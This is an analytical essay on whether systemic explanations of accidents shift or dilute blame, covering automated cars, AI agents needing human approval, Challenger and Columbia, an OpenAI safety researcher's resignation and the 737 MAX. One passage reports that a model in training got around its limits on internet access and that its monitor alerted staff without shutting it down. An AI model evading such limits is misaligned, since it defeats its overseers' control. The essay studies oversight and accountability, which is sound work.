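In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that the delay comes from concentrating on individuals. They distinguish policies that try to change individual behaviour within existing rules (the i-frame) from policies that change the rules themselves, such as taxes and regulation (the s-frame). They had long supported the individual approach but now consider this a mistake, because its results were modest and they suspect that it drew attention and support away from larger reforms. They add that companies opposed to regulation have often promoted the individual approach. The oil company BP, for example, encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprints.

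Loewenstein had already tested part of this claim with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, participants considered a carbon tax. Some were also offered a nudge that would enrol households in green energy unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available. The researchers attribute this to false hope that the nudge could solve the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they corrected participants' beliefs about what the policies would cost and achieve.

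A later paper, *Costly Distractions* (2023), by Hagmann, Liao, Chater and Loewenstein, addresses responsibility more directly. It reports two experiments, with 1,800 people, on policies for climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who read about policies aimed at individuals were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem than those who read about taxes and mandates. They were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

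Other researchers have found less conflict between the two approaches. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating Spillover*, report that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. The size and direction of the effect may depend on whether people see the individual measure as a substitute for reform or as a first step. These experiments measure opinions and small donations, so they provide limited evidence about how legislatures would vote.

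None of these studies tested AI policy. A comparable experiment might test whether lawmakers become less willing to impose liability on developers when offered a campaign to teach people to check chatbots' answers. The results could differ from those of the climate studies, since people have much firmer views about carbon taxes than about AI law.

Chater and Loewenstein's complaint is also compatible with Reason's, which was about causes that the people running a system could not change. A carbon tax affects a whole economy, but it is a single measure that one legislature can pass. A legislature could likewise pass a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm their agents cause, but a recommendation that "the industry improve its culture" would be open to Reason's objection.

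## Where blame falls when only the nearest person is examined

Critics worry that a system-level explanation of an accident lets responsible people escape blame. An explanation that blames only the person at the controls can do this too.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this problem the "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect a technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it.

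Elish argues that automation has moved much of the control from the operator to the software, and so to the people who design, certify and manage it, but responsibility has mostly stayed with the operator. An American aviation rule, for example, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. The rule has been the same for decades, although autopilots now do most of the flying. Elish is writing mainly about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability, but she thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

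### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water drained out. A valve that someone had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup pipes, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

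A front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the trouble with the clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

Elish's other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Brazil to France in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. This caused a stall. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the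 nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two control sticks weren't linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. She also describes a gap in certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control with the specified amount of warning, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

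In both cases, the headlines focused on the nearest people more than the inquiries did. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found systemic problems as well as human failures, and the French investigators listed faults in training and in the feedback the crew received. They also examined earlier flights on which the same type of sensor had iced over. None of those flights had crashed, so it would be wrong to say that the pilots had no chance. The first explanation still matters because it often reaches more people than the final report, and manufacturers have an interest in whom it blames. Boeing, for instance, emphasised the pilots' actions in its early statements about the 737 MAX crashes.

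Elish doesn't think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could only tell that the machine had malfunctioned when patients said they felt pain. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to take the blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. She chose these three cases herself, so they illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is.

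### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's experimental driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

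The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in that situation, because engineers were worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. Vasquez received no alert during that second. Afterwards the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left.

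The car's software detected an object in time to brake but didn't predict that the car would hit it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's shorter account, in which the car detected Herzberg in time to brake, is therefore incomplete.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's braking on.

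Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two.

Uber also had reason to expect that operators would be distracted. It had cameras pointing at them, and in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But supervisors rarely looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber also knew that people might cross outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them, but its software did not account for this.

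Vasquez's own conduct was poor. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put a phone, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

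The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It attributed three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails). It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This system-level account names the operator and still recommends action by Uber, Arizona and the federal road safety regulator.

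Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had been reading work messages on another phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

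The outcome matches the pattern Elish described. Her paper, published before Vasquez was charged, quotes Tempe's police chief saying soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator couldn't be ruled out. But the difference in treatment may also reflect what prosecutors can prove. A phone record and a video are strong evidence against one person, while carelessness spread across a company is harder to prosecute, as the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case showed.

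Uber's decision to use one operator instead of two might have left the road unwatched more often. If two operators each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time. The actual benefit of a second operator could have been smaller, because that person had to make notes on a laptop, or larger, because few people would watch television in front of a colleague. Vasquez didn't choose to work alone, but a court that examined only her conduct would have no reason to ask who made that decision.

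### A jury that considered both the driver and the maker

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He later told the jury he had trusted the technology too much.

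McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, and their case against Tesla went to trial in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to expect too much of it. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed a third of that, about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Although the jury found the driver twice as much at fault as Tesla, Tesla was ordered to pay by far the most. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may not be final.

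The jury found that both McGee and Tesla had behaved badly, so it did not treat McGee as a moral crumple zone. This was easier than in the Uber case because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. But the percentages must add up to 100, so if McGee had behaved even worse, Tesla's share might have fallen even though its design would have been the same. Moral blame doesn't have to be divided this way, because two parties can both be seriously culpable for the same death.

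### Experiments on shared control

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign this kind of blame in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, using invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes.

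When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. They blamed the machine less if the human had also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards the makers of faulty cars, and suggested that governments set safety rules instead of leaving the standards to the courts.

Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to prevent the crash but still put most of the blame on the driver, which is close to what Elish's theory predicts.

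Other experiments suggest the opposite. Peng Liu and Yong Du's *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) compared crashes caused by the human driver with equivalent crashes caused by the automation. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly and blamed the automation and its creators more. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado also found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for similar mistakes.

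These results may be compatible. People seem to blame a machine heavily when it fails by itself, and less when a careless human is also to blame. If so, the operators most at risk of taking too much blame are those whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because whenever the machine causes harm, they will appear to have failed too. However, the participants read short descriptions that told them what each driver had done. Real jurors hear weeks of evidence and argument about what the driver did, and the jury in Miami was not lenient towards Tesla.

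### People who approve what AI agents do

Many companies now use AI agents, systems that turn a goal into a plan and carry it out using other software. Developers often include a human safeguard, such as a prompt asking the user to approve an important action or a button that stops the agent. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control".

Data & Society, the research institute where Elish once led a programme on AI, published a critique of this approach in July 2026. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and can step in before the damage is done. A stop button helps a person step in, but it is of little use if they can't tell when to press it.

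They use an example from another study to show how difficult it can be to see what an agent is doing. Researchers asked a team of five agents which two cities, of all the US cities where presidents were born, are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A user reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to get through the messages, and could have looked up the answer in less time.

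An answer can also be right by luck. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the numbers passed the laboratory's check. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had calculated the numbers.

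More reliable agents may be harder to oversee. Suppose an employee is asked to approve 200 actions a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. A dangerous request will come about once a week, after hundreds of harmless ones that looked much the same. The NTSB made the same point about automated driving, saying that operators of better systems are more likely to become complacent.

If the employee approves the dangerous request, the record will show that a named person clicked "yes", and an inquiry that looks only at the click will blame the employee. Passi and Singh want the inquiry to consider also the developer, which decided what the prompt would display, and the employer, which decided how many prompts one person had to handle. They recommend that developers let users trace each part of an agent's output back to the steps that produced it, and that employers specify who may stop an agent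 or cancel its access and give those people enough time, training and authority. A safety engineer would write duties like these into a control structure.

The report is good evidence that agents are hard to oversee, at least in scientific work. It is weaker evidence about blame, because in none of its cases did an employer or a court hold a user responsible for an agent's mistake. Blame can also fall elsewhere, such as on the model itself. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" obscures the company's responsibility.

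### When the operator really is at fault

These cases weaken the critics' assumption that a narrower explanation produces more accountability. Vasquez's prosecution made her answer for her conduct, but it didn't require anyone at Uber to explain why the car had only one operator, why the videos went unwatched or why the brakes were disabled. The wider inquiry examined those decisions and identified more people who ought to answer for them, but it had no power to punish anyone and didn't make them answer in court.

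Defenders of system-level accounts can also misuse Elish's idea. If every operator is a moral crumple zone, an operator who was watching television is as innocent as one who was watching the road when the car failed. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't be held accountable to society in the same way. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

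Passi and Singh wrote their four conditions for AI agents, but they also help to separate these cases. Vasquez had three weeks of training that covered the system's limitations, and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had a clear view of Herzberg, could take control by braking or steering, and would probably have had enough time to react if she had been looking. The Air France pilots could also control their aircraft, but they were getting confusing information about what it was doing. The operators at Three Mile Island didn't have the reading they needed most.

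Vasquez's best excuse is that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and a tired operator whose attention wandered for a few seconds could fairly use that excuse. It is much less persuasive for someone who had a show playing from the start of the trip, against a rule she had been taught. In Marx's terms for hospitals, her conduct was at least at-risk behaviour and arguably reckless. Uber's failure to check on her is a reason to blame Uber as well, and perhaps to give her a lighter sentence, but it doesn't make her blameless.

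The same applies to a person who approves an agent's actions. An employee who has ten seconds and an unreadable log for each request has a good excuse for missing a dangerous one, but there is no such excuse for an employee who has a clear summary, enough time and the authority to refuse, and who approves everything unread to leave early.

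## Whether structural explanations of accidents excuse managers: the Challenger dispute

Investigators who look beyond the operator usually examine the managers next, but a structural explanation may excuse them too. Sociologists, philosophers and engineers have argued for decades about whether it does so for the managers involved in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

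### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but engineers found one eroded after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and found more damage later. In January 1985, a shuttle launched with the joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and engineers found afterward that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. That July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

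On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers voted to launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so his superior signed it.

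The engineers had struggled to show that cold was the problem, because the rings had also let gas through on a flight at 75°F. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, later counted the undamaged flights too. It found damage on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, but on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, since the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results, but the records already contained evidence of the danger.

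The commission concluded that the joint was badly designed and that the decision to launch was flawed. Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. NASA's top shuttle officials had not heard about the argument.

### How Vaughan explains the decision

Many people took this to mean that managers under pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find such misconduct when she began her research, but rejected that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody had gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, and that the launch resulted from conformity to the organisation's norms.

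In Vaughan's account, each time engineers found an eroded ring, officials acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because its repeated fixes seemed to work.

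The safe returns were weaker evidence than they looked. If each launch had a 5% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of completing the 24 safe flights in a row that preceded *Challenger*'s last launch.

Production pressure made acceptance easier. NASA had promised a shuttle that would fly often and cheaply. It was aiming for 24 flights a year and managed nine in 1985. On Vaughan's account, staff came to see this pressure as a normal part of the job, so it affected what they considered a good reason to delay a launch, without anyone telling them to ignore danger.

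Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from understanding what others know. Reports on the joint grew shorter and left out doubts as they moved up through NASA's flight readiness reviews. AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a note from the US health research agency, attributes the problem partly to a tendency towards secrecy within each group. But structural secrecy doesn't require anyone to hide anything, because even an honest engineer with five minutes to brief a superior will leave things out.

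Finally, Vaughan argues that the managers followed the rules. Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings and then waived it for every flight that followed. A waiver was an official NASA procedure with its own paperwork, although it looks like rule-breaking to an outsider. Marshall also normally expected engineers to support their claims with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers were relying mainly on what they had seen on the recovered rings. Vaughan said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that "behaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal and acceptable" to insiders.

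### The charge that culture has replaced power

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some complex technologies will inevitably have accidents, admired Vaughan's research but disagreed with her conclusion. In the book's 1999 edition, he objected that we miss a great deal when we use culture instead of power as the explanation. He thought managers had used their authority over engineers to get the answer they wanted.

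The philosopher Robert Allinson makes a more directly moral objection in *Saving Human Lives* (2005). He argues that identifiable managers received a warning and overrode it, and that describing this as a cultural process leaves out their ethical choice.

Russell Boisjoly, Ellen Curtis and Eugene Mellican raised a similar concern before Vaughan's book appeared. In *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (1989), a case study of the engineer's conduct, they tried to reclaim individual responsibility from "the diluting context of large organizations". Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. Lund gave similar testimony.

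Both sides accept most of the facts but read them differently.

| Fact | Vaughan's reading | Her critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| NASA and Thiokol kept flying after they found damaged rings | Engineers and managers sincerely judged the risk acceptable | Managers kept using a joint that they knew could kill a crew |
| Marshall demanded numbers about the cold | This was the normal standard for an engineering claim | Managers made the engineers prove that there was a danger |
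| Thiokol's managers voted without the engineers | Managers had the formal authority to settle a disagreement | Managers used that authority to overrule the experts |
| Marshall did not tell NASA's top officials | The rules did not require it once Thiokol had agreed to launch | The people who could have stopped the launch never heard the warning |

Good evidence supports Vaughan's reading of the years before the teleconference. In August 1985 Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the joint. It urged a faster repair but said that flights could safely continue. If managers had been hiding a known danger, it would be odd for the contractor itself to recommend more flights.

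The critics have better evidence about the night before the launch. Thiokol's managers received no new data between the recommendation not to launch and the vote to launch, but an important customer had objected and a senior executive had told Lund to think like a manager. Culture helps explain why Mulloy's demand for numbers seemed proper to him, but authority, not culture, explains why four managers' votes counted and the engineers' views did not.

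The claim that nobody broke a rule is also open to dispute. McDonald argued that NASA wasn't allowed to fly hardware outside its qualified temperature range, and he understood the lower limit for the boosters to be 40°F. The air was about 36°F when *Challenger* took off. Mulloy thought the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which cools slowly. So whether the launch followed the rules depends partly on which reading was right.

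Vaughan's evidence rules out the most dramatic charge, that managers expected a disaster and launched anyway. But her critics can still make the serious charge that managers were careless with other people's lives, because a manager who overrides a warning can be at fault even if he sincerely expects everything to be fine.

### When "anyone would have done the same" is an excuse

Vaughan replied that she was explaining the decision, and that the explanation shows why punishing a few managers wouldn't prevent another accident. She wrote that "mistakes themselves are socially organized and systematically produced", so a replacement in the same post would face the same pressures and receive the same incomplete information. She also objected that public anger at middle managers drew attention away from the politicians and top officials who had given NASA ambitious goals and too little money.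 Her account therefore makes the managers' conduct easier to understand and also extends responsibility to the people above them.

Readers may still draw the conclusion that worries her critics:

1. Anyone in the manager's post would have approved the launch.
2. So approving it revealed no special fault in this manager.
3. So this manager is not culpable.

The third step doesn't follow, because a fault can be common. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment (1963), 26 of 40 participants obeyed orders to give another person what they thought were electric shocks, up to the maximum level. This suggests that the situation was powerful and we shouldn't feel too superior to the 26, but it doesn't make giving the shocks acceptable.

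If anyone in a manager's position would have done the same, whether that excuses the manager depends on the reason. The manager may have a complete excuse if anyone in the job would have lacked a crucial fact. Jesse Moore, the NASA official with final authority over the launch, did not know about the teleconference, and a careful replacement probably wouldn't have known either. It is also an excuse if anyone in the job would have lacked the power to stop the launch. But if anyone would have given in to a customer's displeasure, the pressure makes the fault more understandable without excusing it. Lund had heard the engineers' case, agreed with it earlier that evening, and could have kept to his recommendation.

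The first step isn't quite true either. McDonald had the same employer and customer, and he refused to sign. His refusal shows that someone in a senior post could refuse, though not that most people would have.

A subtler defence relies on the managers' sincerity. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is culpable only if he is culpable for the ignorance. On Vaughan's account, years of reviews had led Mulloy to believe the joint was safe enough. To blame anyone, we would then have to find an earlier point at which he or somebody else knowingly fell short, and each review may have looked reasonable at the time.

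But if each review accepts damage 10% worse than the last, the accepted damage nearly doubles in seven flights, even though no single review approved a large change. That is a good reason to compare each flight with the original requirement as well as with the previous flight. The original design allowed for no erosion, and NASA had listed the joint since 1982 as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. A project manager has a duty to remember the original requirement, so the gradual drift is a weaker excuse for Mulloy than it would be for a junior engineer who arrived in 1985.

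### Who answered for Challenger and Columbia

The *Challenger* managers suffered mostly career consequences. Mulloy and several other Marshall officials left NASA or retired within about a year, and Thiokol moved some of its managers to other jobs. The company gave up $10 million in fees without admitting liability, and nobody faced criminal charges. Thiokol also took responsibilities away from McDonald, who had tried to stop the launch, after he told the commission about the engineers' objections. It restored him only after members of Congress protested.

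On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch 16 days earlier. Foam had broken off on many previous flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. During the mission, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort to get them.

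That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". Vaughan helped write the chapter comparing the two disasters and returned to the subject in *System Effects*. She explains that the shuttle was still experimental, although NASA treated it as operational, so every mission produced anomalies on many parts. Eroded O-rings and falling foam didn't stand out among them, and continuing to launch made sense to the people making the decisions.

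The recurrence supports Vaughan's point about prevention. The managers of 1986 had gone, and their successors made a very similar mistake, so replacing the managers was not enough. But that doesn't show that either group was blameless.

The board did not try to punish anyone, and it promised many witnesses confidentiality so that they would speak freely, as aviation investigators do. Its report still described the decisions of named managers. NASA reassigned Ham and two other shuttle managers before the report came out, and no official was prosecuted. These consequences were mild, but so were those for most of the managers after *Challenger*, when the commission had put more emphasis on a bad decision. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they don't suggest that the structural explanation spared the managers.

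The board also examined decisions made above the managers' level. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had set a target of 19 February 2004 for completing the core of the International Space Station, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. O'Keefe remained in charge until 2005. The board criticised the White House and Congress for the strain their decisions had put on the shuttle programme, but it had no power over either.

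"Leaders create culture," the board wrote. "It is their responsibility to change it." The board also proposed an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers to them, with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or cost. An official who wanted to launch on time could not then also waive a safety requirement for the boosters.

### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

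On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, and helped draft its framework for deciding when a model is too risky to release.

Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its problems and improving the safeguards. He argues that this method guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. He cites the Hugging Face intrusion and a later case in which a model in training got around its limits on internet access. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, explains that the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut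 the model down automatically, as its designers had intended.

Like Vaughan, Robinson doesn't blame bad people. His former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", he writes in a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), but he says the company is failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He blames the extreme confidence of people who have succeeded in Silicon Valley, and "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, a phrase quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

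That explanation doesn't name anyone. The Ukrainian report *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) observes that much other coverage of OpenAI has concentrated on its chief executive, Sam Altman, while Robinson suggests that the company's problems are those of Silicon Valley in general. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, was more direct when he resigned in 2024. He complained that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but Fortune (2025) reports that he also said he had been disagreeing with the company's leadership.

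Robinson's examples are easier to trace to particular people than his diagnosis that "Silicon Valley is overconfident," which gives an investigator no one to question. Someone at OpenAI approves each launch date, and some team had to make sure that the automatic shutdown worked. An investigator could ask who tested the shutdown and whether anyone pointed out that the schedule left too little time to test it.

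It is also unclear whether OpenAI has normalised deviance in Vaughan's sense. Finding a fault and repairing it is ordinary engineering. NASA went wrong when it changed its idea of acceptable damage and kept flying the same joint. To show that OpenAI had done something similar, a critic would need evidence that it relaxed its limits on agents' behaviour after an incident to fit what the agents had done. Robinson's essay gives an informed insider's judgement, but it doesn't compare the limits before and after an incident. Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in alignment tests, so in that case it acted on a warning rather than treating it as normal. The company replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

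If Robinson is right about the culture, OpenAI's leaders have less excuse than NASA's middle managers did. In Vaughan's account, those managers did not recognise the danger as exceptional. OpenAI's leaders have had warning from public incidents, departing staff and a member of their own board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board, wrote that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. A director who believes this can ask the chief executive what the company will delay because of that risk.

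Executives and boards have more power than engineers to change the culture. Edgar Schein, who studied organisational culture at MIT, argued that leaders shape it mainly through what they pay attention to, what they reward, how they spend money, whom they promote and how they react to a crisis. An engineer can object to a launch, but executives decide whether objecting helps or harms the engineer's career. The board can replace executives who won't change. Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and executives could start hiring them before attitudes improve.

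Robinson had little of this power. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace. Some less sympathetic readers suggested that people who quit AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they had sold. His finances might affect how much we admire him, but they are irrelevant to whether the shutdown worked.

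He also argues that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies. A legislature could create such an incentive by requiring each developer to name the executive who approves a launch and a separate official who has no launch target and can refuse exceptions to the safety rules. OpenAI's board could appoint both without waiting for a law.

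## The Boeing 737 MAX: systemic findings and what followed from them

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and the crashes killed 346 people in total. Several official inquiries gave system-level accounts of the causes, and regulators, prosecutors and civil juries have since had more than seven years to act, so the case is a good test of whether such findings hinder accountability.

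### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A sensor on each side of the nose measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

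The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked and what the flight recorders showed:

1. A faulty sensor reported that the angle was much too high. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight, and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight.
2. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, so it did nothing until the pilots retracted the flaps after take-off.
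3. MCAS then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, for nine or ten seconds, which pushed the nose down.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel.
5. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

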